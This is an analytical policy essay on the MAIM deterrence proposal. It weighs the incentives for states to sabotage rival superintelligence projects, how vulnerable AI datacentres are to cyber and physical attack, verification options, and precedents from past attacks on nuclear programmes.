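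Better information is the best remedy for mistaken attacks. If inspectors lowered the rival's suspicion of an innocent datacentre from 25 percent to 2 percent, the rival would leave it alone even if cheap cyberattacks were available. If they raised its suspicion of a real recursion to 90 percent, the rival would attack with or without that cheap option. Cheap sabotage is therefore much safer with inspections, but a state can build cyberweapons by itself, while inspections need the consent of the state being inspected. Spying can replace inspections in part, though it leaves more room for the doubts that Arnold raised in AI Frontiers.

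Another remedy is to reduce L. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes that the United States decide not to pose an existential threat to its adversaries, even if its AI would let it overpower them. Greater confidence in this might be enough to keep them from starting a preventive war. In the illustration, lowering L from 100 to 40 raises the threshold for an attack that would do the attacker little harm from 10 percent to 25 percent. Delaney doubts that such a promise could bind a country after it had won, because the usual international pressures would no longer apply. He suggests writing it into the rules that American AI systems follow, so that they would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but he thinks Washington may be unwilling to constrain itself that much.

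A crisis over another issue could suddenly change how states weigh an attack. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, an AI race would make a Taiwan Strait crisis more likely to lead to war. Delaney points out that once fighting had begun over Taiwan, attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish. China would already have suffered much of the retaliation by then, so the threat of it would do less to deter an attack on a datacentre.

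### Putting the two decisions together

Both halves of the illustration depend on s, the chance that an attack works. Sabotage has to be launched and then has to work, so the racing state's p is the chance that its rival attacks multiplied by s. If s is 0.5, p can't exceed 0.5 even if an attack is certain. A state with a prize of 100 and a further loss of 100 would therefore race if it saw any chance that its rival wouldn't attack.

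On those numbers, the rival can have good reason to attack even though the threat fails to deter the project. The result would be sabotage, perhaps escalation, and a race that continues between attacks, which is the combination Rehman and his co-authors feared.

If sabotage were more reliable, with s at 0.8, the same state would hold back once it thought an attack was more than about 63 percent likely. With K at only 10, it would still race even if it were certain of an attack, because the sabotage would fail too often. Deterrence therefore needs effective sabotage, a substantial further loss, and a rival that looks willing to attack. Cheaper cyberattacks make the rival look more willing, but they don't add to the further loss if they harm only the project.

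### What published models add

Katzke and Futerman come closest to a formal model of these incentives. They assume that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, which requires a sudden leap in capability and a way around nuclear deterrence. They also assume that states are well informed and prioritize their own survival. They adopt these assumptions without defending them, because advocates of an American race need them too, and examine what follows.

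An American superintelligence project would look like an existential threat to China and Russia. It could avoid a significant risk of great-power conflict only if its adversaries did not understand what superintelligence meant, the United States could keep the project secret, or the adversaries thought they could win the race. The first condition contradicts the assumption that states are well informed, and secrecy is unlikely at the required scale. If the adversaries think they can win, the race has to be close, so the United States could not be confident of winning it.

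Katzke and Futerman add the dangers of losing control of the AI and of concentrating power within the winning country, and conclude that states face a "trust dilemma". Each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. This supports the idea behind MAIM that stalemate can be better for everyone than a race. But they treat attacks as one of the reasons not to race, and they recommend verification and cooperation without testing whether a standing threat of sabotage would be stable.

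*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a useful comparison with nuclear weapons. In its model of a nuclear standoff, a larger potential disaster makes a state more reluctant to strike first. A first strike has a chance π of disarming the enemy and otherwise leads to a disaster with a loss of D. Ignoring the fixed cost of acting, a strike is worthwhile only if the value of victory exceeds D × (1 − π) / π. If D is 1,000 and the chance of disarming the enemy is 10 percent, victory must be worth more than 9,000.

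This restraint disappears in the paper's race to AGI. Waiting does not reduce the risk of global catastrophe, because the other player may cause it anyway. The threshold for deploying a system is therefore the same however severe the disaster would be. The model also assumes that nobody can credibly threaten a second strike.

The condition for a nuclear first strike has the same form as the racing state's condition in the illustration above, with D replacing K and π replacing 1 − p. If MAIM's threat of sabotage were credible, a state would expect a loss from racing that it could avoid by waiting. The threat could restrain a state that shared dangers had failed to restrain, but whether it would be large and reliable enough is still an open question.

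Much of the formal work on AI races gives states no way to attack each other's projects. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), for example, models states that can only race or pause. In one outcome, a cautious leader pauses while a weaker rival races to catch up. That leader would have an obvious reason to consider sabotage, but the model doesn't include that option. Conclusions about MAIM's stability still rest mainly on informal argument.

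Delaney puts rough odds on his version of the argument. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through maiming attacks. If China does, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25 percent for the whole sequence.

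By the same figures, there is about a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. The United States might then continue in protected facilities, or it might retaliate. These figures are one researcher's judgements, and Delaney says that the steps affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response. Even though he takes the logic of MAIM seriously, he puts the chance of failure after an attack at about two-thirds of the chance of success.

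### Whether the dangers belong to any race

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that premature attacks would make conflict more likely, but reply, as they do elsewhere, that any race to superintelligence carries this danger. They write that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and take no cooperative measures. They see the proposal as a safer outlet for pressures that already exist.

They are right about a large part of the problem, because a rival's fear of domination and its limited ability to see what foreign laboratories are doing both exist without MAIM, and together could produce a preventive attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly describes a regime based on threats of sabotage as a possible default, and as probably safer than an international arms race, although states could still build misaligned AI under it.

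But some of the danger comes from the proposal itself. Preparing cyberattacks and leaving datacentres exposed both make an attack easier to launch, so a government needs less confidence before it acts. Hendrycks and Khoja can argue that credible deterrence justifies this danger, but they can't attribute it to races in general.

The reply also depends on what states would otherwise do. Writers on preventive war disagree widely about how likely it is, and *Demonstrating Restraint* places Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. Mazarr expects gradual progress to reduce the temptation to use violence. If he is right, a public threat of sabotage would add a danger to a fairly stable rivalry. But if governments come to fear a sudden loss of power, the defenders' comparison with an unmanaged race becomes much more convincing.

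Hendrycks and Khoja rely on escalation ladders and regular communication to make the rivalry safer, and a gradual response would give both governments time to negotiate. Delaney agrees that small early attacks could show that China is serious without jumping from rhetoric to nuclear strikes. A gradual response answers part of the RAND objection, because it gives a frightened government options between doing nothing and starting a war. But it doesn't give that government better evidence of what its rival is doing, and a state hiding a recursion would offer the same reassurances as an innocent one.

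Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the argument that a racing state has little to lose. They say MAIM would be useful even against a state that raced at all costs. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. If it still refused to negotiate, its rivals would know that it was belligerent and could decide more confidently what to do next.

The claim about slowing a racer is more persuasive. A delay can let rivals catch up, so that superintelligence no longer brings a monopoly. If this reduced the prize from 100 to 40, a further loss of 100 would deter a racer when the chance of sabotage was above 0.29, rather than 0.5. Delaney also considers partial success more likely. On his definitions, sabotage has about a 42 percent chance of delaying American AI by six months, compared with 25 percent for the full sequence in which the United States also backs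 down.

However, a state that slows itself down by fortifying its project also takes away its rivals' safer ways to stop it. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. The delay might be worth that risk if states used it to agree on inspections or limits. Without an agreement, rivals would have fewer ways to stop the project short of war when the delay ended.

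Fortification is also poor evidence of belligerence. A government with no plan to dominate anyone might protect its datacentres because foreign strategists had recommended sabotaging them. Mazarr advises the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure so that nobody can gain from striking first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making the AI industry more resilient to deter conflict. Mueller co-wrote the 2025 commentary as well. If the American government took this advice to prevent a war, it could, on Hendrycks and Khoja's reasoning, look to China as if it were preparing a bid for dominance.

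## Whether AI projects can be stopped by sabotage

A threat of sabotage deters a project only to the extent that the sabotage would work. Hendrycks and colleagues write of the "relative ease" of sabotaging a destabilising project, and their claim that MAIM is the default depends on that. But an attack can delay a project without stopping it. Denial is harder, because the rival has to miss its goal permanently, or at least for as long as the goal matters. An attacker can also steal the model, which closes the gap between the attacker and the owner but leaves the owner free to continue.

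### Why the targets look easy

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first, ahead of Colossus 2 in Memphis, which had led in September. Each of these two sites can draw more electricity than the city of San Diego uses on average. The four largest sites by power are also the four largest by computing capacity, which Epoch AI measures in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same peak performance.

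| Site | Owner | Power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 946 | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

These are outsiders' estimates, and the power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues' case is stronger because outsiders can make such estimates. Epoch AI's researchers work from satellite images, permits and company announcements, and sometimes infer a site's power from its visible cooling equipment. An intelligence service can do the same and more. Few places can supply a gigawatt, which also narrows the search. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, American companies favour states such as Texas, which have plenty of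 natural gas and lighter regulation.

Finding a large datacentre is easier than knowing what it does. Epoch AI says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that even after a perfect analysis of a site, "we may still be in the dark about who uses it". One site can also run many unrelated jobs at once, so a saboteur could hit the right building without affecting the project.

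Datacentre buildings are fragile. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reported that when Iranian drones hit Amazon's cloud datacentres in the Gulf in March 2026, one that landed near the Bahrain facility damaged it. The guards, fences and alarms at such sites are designed to keep out intruders, not missiles. In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026), Joe Dominguez, who runs the power company Constellation, asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone can take out.

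The Iranian strikes are good evidence that a datacentre is easy to damage once a weapon reaches it, but much weaker evidence that a weapon would reach one deep inside a nuclear-armed country. A cheap drone launched across the Gulf can't reach Memphis. An analyst cited in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) argues that datacentres are no more vulnerable to ballistic missiles than oil refineries, which Gulf states have long defended.

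The other weakness is corporate security, which Hendrycks and Khoja call "remarkably lax" at most AI companies. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a separate assessment by the AI policy think tank IAPS, concludes that AI datacentres are not on track to be secure against advanced state attackers. It adds that security is simpler and cheaper to include from the outset, so datacentres that companies are now building without it could stay exposed for years.

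Stronger security could reduce this exposure. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes datacentres at Security Level 5, the level meant to withstand the most capable states, and says that developers could build them today with proven technology. But the design protects trained models while they are in use, and it requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. It could protect part of an intelligence recursion, but the AIs doing the research would also have to run experiments and train their successors, which is hard to reconcile with fixed software.

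The supply of chips may be the most attractive target. Hendrycks and Khoja say that powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware "for months or years", though they don't say how they arrived at that range. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI datacentre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a developer that got no new chips for a year would miss more than a threefold increase. But its existing chips would keep running, so if it already had a model capable of a recursion, a blockade would limit the size of the recursion but not prevent it.

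### Burying or hiding a datacentre

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground datacentre can take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would raise a project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They give no source or calculation for either figure.

Larry Hall, who owns a company that sells space in bunkers, provides the closest thing to an outside check. He told Jones that building underground in the United States costs over $2,000 per square foot, about twice as much as building above ground, and takes more than three years, compared with one and a half to three for an ordinary site. A shelter the size of an average datacentre might cost $200 million, not including power, cooling and servers.

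Hall's numbers are much lower, but he has a commercial interest in making bunkers sound affordable, and most of his clients want something smaller than an average datacentre. Hendrycks and colleagues are considering the world's largest supercomputer, which would be far harder to cool underground. Adding ten times as many chips later would be prohibitively difficult.

The comparison still raises a doubt about what the paper's cost figure means. A project's total cost presumably includes its chips, which the developer would have to buy wherever it put them. "Several hundred billion" therefore doesn't show how much burial adds, and a government that thought its survival was at stake might be willing to pay the extra amount.

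Time is probably the bigger obstacle. If the largest sites keep doubling in capacity every seven months, a bunker planned to match them will have less than a tenth of their capacity if it opens two years late. Governments may accept that disadvantage. The United Arab Emirates is considering underground datacentres after the Iranian strikes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

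A state could also try to hide a smaller site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater datacentre could support a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents, but only under demanding conditions. That is about 9 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. It equals the capacity of the leading datacentre in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, so the best hidden site might be only a few years behind the best visible one.

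Repairs would be much easier in a mine or excavated cavern than on the seabed, and the builders could pass the work off as mining. Satellites have a good chance of detecting an underwater site during construction, especially if investigators also track the supply of parts, but a poor chance afterwards. An underground site is easier to disguise during construction but may be easier to find once it is running.

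### What survives an attack

Developers save copies of a model as it trains. In his MIRI essay, Abecassis points out that they also track the model's performance closely, so they can go back to the last good copy if someone tampers with it. A developer that noticed the damage three weeks after the tampering would lose about three weeks of training, plus the time needed to find the cause and fix the vulnerability.

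Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that the developer may never notice the sabotage, because training runs are unpredictable even when nothing is wrong. This helps the saboteur, and Abecassis accepts that damage might go unnoticed at first. But a company that has spent billions of dollars on a run has good reason to investigate a poor result, and after a second or third failure it would find it hard to blame bad luck.

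Physical destruction is harder to undo. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that six months after the strikes, Amazon said it could not recover data held only in its Bahrain region or in one of its three UAE zones. The damage in Bahrain spanned several zones, which was more than the system's built-in redundancy could handle. The attack put the sites out of action for at least half a year, but it did not stop most of the work that depended on them, because most customers in both places had moved elsewhere, some by using backups.

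These were cloud datacentres, and there is no sign that anyone was training a leading AI model in them. An AI developer could easily save its files, but would find it much harder to replace hundreds of thousands of chips. A computer scientist told Jones that the cheapest way to protect data is to keep copies in different regions. The same is true of model weights, although each extra copy gives thieves another opportunity to steal them.

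The chips are also spread over several sites and owners. If Colossus 2 were lost, the other three sites in the table would still have a combined 2.6 million H100-equivalents. Abilene alone has about 92 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, so the loss would set back the capacity of the country's largest site by about a month of growth at the recent pace.

The company using the site would suffer more, because it couldn't take over a competitor's machines, though it might rent them. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, and Anthropic also uses Amazon's New Carlisle site. A government that regarded the project as vital could order other companies to free up machines for it. Abecassis expects cyberattacks to be limited too, because different organisations run different hardware, and some would probably spot an attack and switch off their machines before it reached everything.

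Developers could go further and train a single model across several sites. This is harder than using one site, because the chips have to exchange results throughout training and the links between sites are slower than the wiring inside a building. Epoch AI has projected that the largest training run could need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years, more than double what Colossus 2 has now. At the recent rate of growth, a single site would reach that size in about eight months, so commercial pressure alone may not push developers to spread out frontier training. The threat of attack under a MAIM regime would be a stronger reason to do so.

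A more serious problem for MAIM is that the dangerous step may not need a giant training run. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that large runs could be relatively easy to sabotage, but if a little further training of an existing model were enough, rivals might get no warning and have little to attack.

The same paper notes that once an AI can automate AI research, a state may need only limited computing power and very little time to break out. Countries might have to delete such systems and go back to weaker ones, which would be difficult to verify. Sabotage therefore works best while a project still depends on a few huge machines, and becomes less effective as the project approaches the recursion that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

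### How delay could become denial, and where theft fits

Repeated delays can add up to denial if each attack sets the project back by at least as much time as passes before the next one. Less severe attacks only postpone completion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project needs 12 more months of undisturbed work. One attack that sets it back two months would extend this to 14 months. If such an attack came every six months, the project would make four months of progress in each half-year and finish in 18 months.

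*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* questions whether repeated sabotage is viable, because each attack may use up a method and prompt the victim to strengthen its defences. The first success in a covert campaign would therefore probably be the easiest. A government could save its best methods for the moment that mattered most, but it would then need excellent intelligence to know when that moment had come.

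Unlike sabotage, theft leaves the owner's model intact. A state that is nine months behind can catch up by stealing the leading model, but the owner continues its research and pulls ahead again unless the thief keeps stealing. The thief also needs chips to run the model. Huawei's datacentre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A site that size could run far fewer copies of a stolen AI researcher than Colossus 2 could.

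Hendrycks and colleagues include theft of model weights in their example of an escalation ladder, alongside covert attacks on training. Theft makes sense as a way to prevent a monopoly. But it does nothing to prevent loss of control of the AI, the other danger that is supposed to justify MAIM. It probably makes that danger worse, because two governments would then have the model and each would know that the other was about to improve it.

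### Whether AI helps the attacker or the defender

AI could also make cyber sabotage easier. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI systems skilled at hacking would make catastrophic attacks easier for rogue actors. Intelligence agencies could also use such systems to attempt operations that once needed scarce experts.

Defenders get the same AI tools as saboteurs. *Against racing to AGI* argues that AI could monitor projects thoroughly enough to make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. RAND's design relies partly on formal methods, which prove mathematically that critical components behave as intended. If AI makes such proofs easier to produce, developers could protect much more of their software with them.

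Attackers probably have the advantage in the short run, because AI companies have large, fast-changing systems full of ordinary office software, and a saboteur needs only one way in. The advantage may later shift to defenders. The country closest to superintelligence will usually have the best AI for finding flaws in its own systems, and can use it before anyone else has access. Its project, which rivals most want to stop, could then be the hardest for them to penetrate.

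### The state of verification technology

Inspections would help a government avoid sabotaging the wrong site, but it would first have to get inspectors in, which is a separate political problem. Inspection technology is also uneven.

Chip location checks are the simplest idea. Each chip would report its location, so a large unexplained group of chips would stand out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the protocols as relatively straightforward but warns that someone could fake a location by tampering with the chip or with the signals it relies on. Current chips are probably not secure enough to prevent this. Location checks may still catch a smuggler, but they are less convincing against a state that has the chips in its own buildings and can assign its best engineers to tampering with them.

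On-site inspection has a longer history. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) models AI inspections on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors compare nuclear facilities with their declared designs. Human inspectors could check that a datacentre had no hidden room full of chips, and could install cameras to check that nobody moved or altered the declared chips.

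That works only at sites that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that satellites are most useful as a first filter for sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents (less than 1 percent of Colossus 2's computing power). Any state with satellites can use them without permission, but the images are unlikely to distinguish AI datacentres from other kinds, so investigators need further evidence. Electricity records could provide some of it, since datacentres draw a high, steady load, unlike most commercial buildings. A hidden site with its own generators would not appear in those records.

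The most ambitious proposal is an AI inspector that would report only whether a project is complying. Hendrycks and colleagues called this "speculative but increasingly plausible" in 2025. Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja said follow-up work on location checks and AI-assisted inspections gave an "early yet promising" picture.

The host would need to be sure that such an inspector can't leak secrets, and the foreign government would need to be sure that the host hasn't tampered with it or hidden part of the work from it. The inspector would run on hardware in the host's building, so, like location checks, it would be unreliable if the host can interfere with the chips. Governments can already find most large datacentres, but nobody has shown that they could tell, without seeing a rival's secrets, whether a datacentre is being used to answer customers' questions or to improve a model that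 does AI research.

### How much each rung can achieve

Espionage doesn't delay a project by itself, but it can narrow a rival's lead if it includes theft. There is good support for the claim that covert sabotage can delay a project while corporate security stays weak. A reasonable guess is that each successful attempt would cause a delay of weeks or months, and that later attempts would achieve less. Sabotage is unlikely to stop a project altogether, because developers keep saved copies of their work and engineers may suspect sabotage.

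An open cyberattack can probably cause a longer delay if it damages equipment as well as files. The case for denial is again weak, because the victim knows about the attack and can move its work to other sites. Abecassis expects such attacks to only slow a project, and the fact that the largest sites are divided among several owners supports his view.

Missiles and drones can disable a particular datacentre, as the Gulf strikes showed. To stop a whole project, an attacker would have to destroy enough of the large sites, and cut off the chip supply for long enough, that the developer couldn't rebuild in time. Against the United States, that would mean repeatedly attacking sites in several states, and a smaller hidden site might still have a copy of the model. China's sites may be smaller, but its government can hide them better.

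Broader hostilities could make a government abandon a project that its rivals cannot destroy. That would be deterrence by punishment, and its success would depend on how much the government was willing to lose.

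## What past sabotage of weapons programmes shows

Governments have attacked each other's nuclear programmes since 1942, and that record can be used to test the guess that sabotage mostly delays a programme. In the first attempt, British commandos failed to destroy the Norsk Hydro plant in occupied Norway, which made the heavy water that German reactor research needed. Allied bombers set production back by a few months in November 1943, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the plant's heavy water in 1944. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities in states that had no nuclear weapons.

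*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) compared 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. The peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. The wartime attacks were less effective, because bombs missed or the attacker didn't know where the important sites were. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, some Iraqi facilities escaped damage because the United States didn't know they existed.

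The attacks that worked came long before the target was close to a bomb. This pattern fits MAIM poorly, because MAIM's main red line, an intelligence recursion, comes late in a project. A government that followed the pattern would attack years earlier, when the project still looked like ordinary business and an attack would be hardest to justify.

There is little evidence on peacetime attacks, however. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, January 2012) counted only two since 1941, both by Israel.

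### China, 1960–64

Hendrycks and colleagues give two precedents for preventive action against a rising rival, neither of which led to an attack. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, reconstructed the Chinese case from declassified documents. President Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb might be the worst event of the decade. An official later recalled him wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy China's nuclear facilities, since there were only a couple.

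American intelligence on China's bomb programme was poor despite a huge effort with spy planes and satellites. Analysts assumed that China would use plutonium, as the other nuclear powers had for their first bombs, so they concentrated on a suspected reactor at Baotou while a plant at Lanzhou was enriching uranium. In August 1964 they correctly identified the test site at Lop Nur but expected no test before the end of the year. On 15 October, CIA scientists revised this to "sometime within the next six to eight months". China tested a uranium bomb the next day. This is a good precedent for Arnold's fear that observers of AI might watch the wrong input.

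Kennedy's officials first looked for partners to act against China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 his envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who replied that a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained. Taiwan was more willing and offered commandos, but Kennedy asked whether the Chinese would shoot down the planes carrying them. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff drew up a plan for a conventional air attack, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack.

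Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, produced the most careful analysis. In April 1964 he estimated that an attack would delay China's nuclear programme by perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground, with stronger air defences. It might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and the United States couldn't be sure it had found every target. Johnson had already argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the real balance of power, which made these risks hard to justify.

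On 15 September 1964, weeks before an election, President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' recommendation to let China's nuclear test happen rather than launch an unprovoked attack alone. They kept the option of an attack open in case of war with China. They also approached Moscow again, but it still showed no interest.

On the day of its first nuclear test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it did not attack its neighbours afterwards, as Kennedy had feared it would. Burr and Richelson have no doubt that a US attack on China's nuclear programme would have done far more harm than good.

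A defender of MAIM could fairly say that officials held back because they came to see a Chinese bomb as tolerable, and that nobody could see a strategic monopoly that way. But Kennedy had also thought a Chinese bomb intolerable before anyone had studied the question closely. Officials alarmed by a rival's AI project might be making the same mistake or might be right, and they would have to decide on similarly incomplete evidence.

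In November 1964, after the decision against an attack, McNamara still thought China's nuclear sites would be worth attacking if the United States began heavy bombing of North Vietnam. This supports Delaney's point that a war over something else could make an attack on AI infrastructure easier to contemplate.

### Osirak and the dispute over its effects

Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and it was under international safeguards. Iranian jets had attacked it the previous September, with little effect. According to Fuhrmann, the Israeli raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and destroyed Israel.

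Supporters of the raid point out that Iraq still had no bomb when the United States fought it ten years later. Dick Cheney, then the US defence secretary, thanked the Israeli pilots for making that war easier. France also refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme after the raid, which Fuhrmann and Kreps count as an indirect benefit. Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, has claimed that Iraq's programme was "never fully resumed".

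Yadlin's claim is hard to defend. A Belfer Center article finds that the attack on the reactor led Iraq to pursue nuclear weapons with far more focus and determination, and that Iraq was close to being able to build them when the 1991 war interrupted its work. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* cites the scholars Malfrid Hegghammer, Dan Reiter and Richard Betts against him. They argue that losing the reactor persuaded Iraq's elite that the country needed its own deterrent.

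The raid may still have delayed Iraq by removing one route to a bomb, though Iraq spent the next decade on others. Whether Iraq would have got a bomb sooner with the reactor depends on what it could have done with a French-built plant under inspection, which nobody can settle. There is better evidence that the raid made Iraq more determined and led it to hide the work.

An attack on an AI company could have a similar effect. Today's leading projects are commercial and fairly easy to spy on. A government whose best company had just lost a datacentre might take over the work, spread it across secret sites and give it far more money. The attacker would then have gained some months, but would find the project much harder to monitor.

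Israel's 2007 strike on a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria is a better example of success. Israel destroyed the reactor before it began operating, Syria bulldozed what was left, and few governments complained. President George W. Bush had turned down an Israeli request for the United States to bomb it because he expected "severe blowback". But Syria, like Iraq in 1981, had a single critical site and depended on foreign help to build it. A leading AI developer has several sites to fall back on. Its reliance on suppliers for advanced chips is the closest equivalent to Syria's dependence on foreign help.

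### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the nearest precedent for covert sabotage of an AI project. The worm changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while the operators' screens showed normal readings, so Iranian engineers had reason to blame their own machines until security researchers discovered the worm in 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel.

In his MIRI essay, Abecassis writes that Stuxnet "likely only affected 11%" of the centrifuges it could have. This fits the common technical estimate that Iran took about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 machines out of service around the end of 2009. But that estimate relies on international inspectors' counts of installed centrifuges, and Iran's machines often broke down even without sabotage, so the 11 percent is only a rough measure of the damage. It also doesn't directly show how long the programme was delayed.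 Iran replaced the machines within months and continued enriching uranium.

An AI developer could probably recover from a loss of that size quickly. At the recent rate of growth in datacentre capacity, a site that lost 11 percent of its chips would regain that capacity in about five weeks, assuming the developer had found the cause and could still buy chips.

Stuxnet did not set off an open crisis, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope the same would be true of covert sabotage of AI projects. Iran built up its own hacking forces in the following years, and American prosecutors later charged Iranians with attacks on US banks that began in late 2011. It is unclear how far those attacks were revenge for Stuxnet, since Iran was also under heavy sanctions. Neither the worm nor its discovery persuaded Iran to give up enriching uranium.

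### The attacks on Iran since June 2025

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja made their comparison with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Israel had opened a large air campaign against Iran that June, and the United States had joined in by bombing the main nuclear sites. *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) called Israel's campaign the most complex and ambitious air offensive in the country's history.

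This was a preventive attack. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability* (2025) groups it with Israel's earlier strikes on Osirak and al-Kibar. The campaign took years of preparation. The Bulletin's *Israel and the US strike Iran* (2026) recounts how Israel had already weakened Iran's ally Hezbollah, killed Iranian generals and destroyed S-300 air defences. By the time Israel attacked, Iran had lost much of its ability to resist or retaliate. Neither the United States nor China could expect to weaken the other that much before attacking its datacentres.

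The attacks damaged the programme, but estimates of the delay were short. An early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at less than six months, and Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought that Iran could resume enrichment within months. In September, Eisenstadt (2025), in *The Risk and Reward of Preventive Strikes Against Iran*, still considered the extent of the damage unclear. He thought the strikes could strengthen Iranians who wanted a bomb, but also those who preferred to keep the option of building one without doing so.

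Other governments reacted more mildly than many had feared. A Lawfare article argues that many countries accepted the American strikes because they were limited, and that the strikes may have reinforced the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons. That reading was reasonable while the ceasefire held.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. According to the Stimson Center, President Trump's aims now included destroying Iran's missiles, sinking its navy and removing its leaders, as well as preventing it from getting a nuclear weapon. The attacks killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran's retaliation hit targets in the Gulf states, including Amazon's datacentres.

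Iran's nuclear programme still had its most important material. After Khamenei's death, CFR's *Better Than Nothing Deals* estimated that Iran retained enough uranium enriched to 60 percent for about twelve weapons, if it chose to finish the work with its remaining facilities. Satellite images showed repairs at the Isfahan complex months after the 2025 strikes. Before those strikes, the Washington Institute predicted that some capability would survive an attack and that Iran would almost certainly try to rebuild.

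Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison is therefore less encouraging than it may have looked in 2025. It supports their claim that states will use force to stop a rival from gaining a decisive weapon. But two far stronger air forces could not take away Iran's option to build a nuclear weapon in their first round of strikes, and they returned eight months later with much wider aims. Escalating sabotage is supposed to stop a project before the conflict spreads, but in Iran it began with a computer worm, and the uranium was still there years later when the country's leadership was attacked.

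It is also doubtful that the threat of attack deterred Iran. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) examines the period from October 2023 to January 2025, when Iran's leaders concluded that showing off the programme might invite an attack. They decided against rushing to build a bomb, but quietly advanced their work on weapons while trying to lower tensions abroad. The threat affected how Iran proceeded, partly by pushing the most sensitive work into secrecy.

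Iran held back from building a bomb and was attacked anyway. The same study finds that Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew. A government near the threshold of an intelligence recursion might conclude that it should have stopped much earlier, or that it should finish as fast as possible. MAIM can encourage the first conclusion only if states believe that their rivals will leave them alone once they stop.

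### Whether states would sit by

Abecassis agrees with *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* that states can't be expected to "sit idly by" during unrestricted AI development. The broadest statistical evidence for this is in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009), which covers every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. States accepted substantial consequences when they thought a particular country's bomb would seriously threaten them.

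A history of violent conflict was one of the main predictors. Other researchers reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same result for violent conflict as the 2010 journal version. This confirms the calculation but doesn't test whether the finding would hold under different assumptions.

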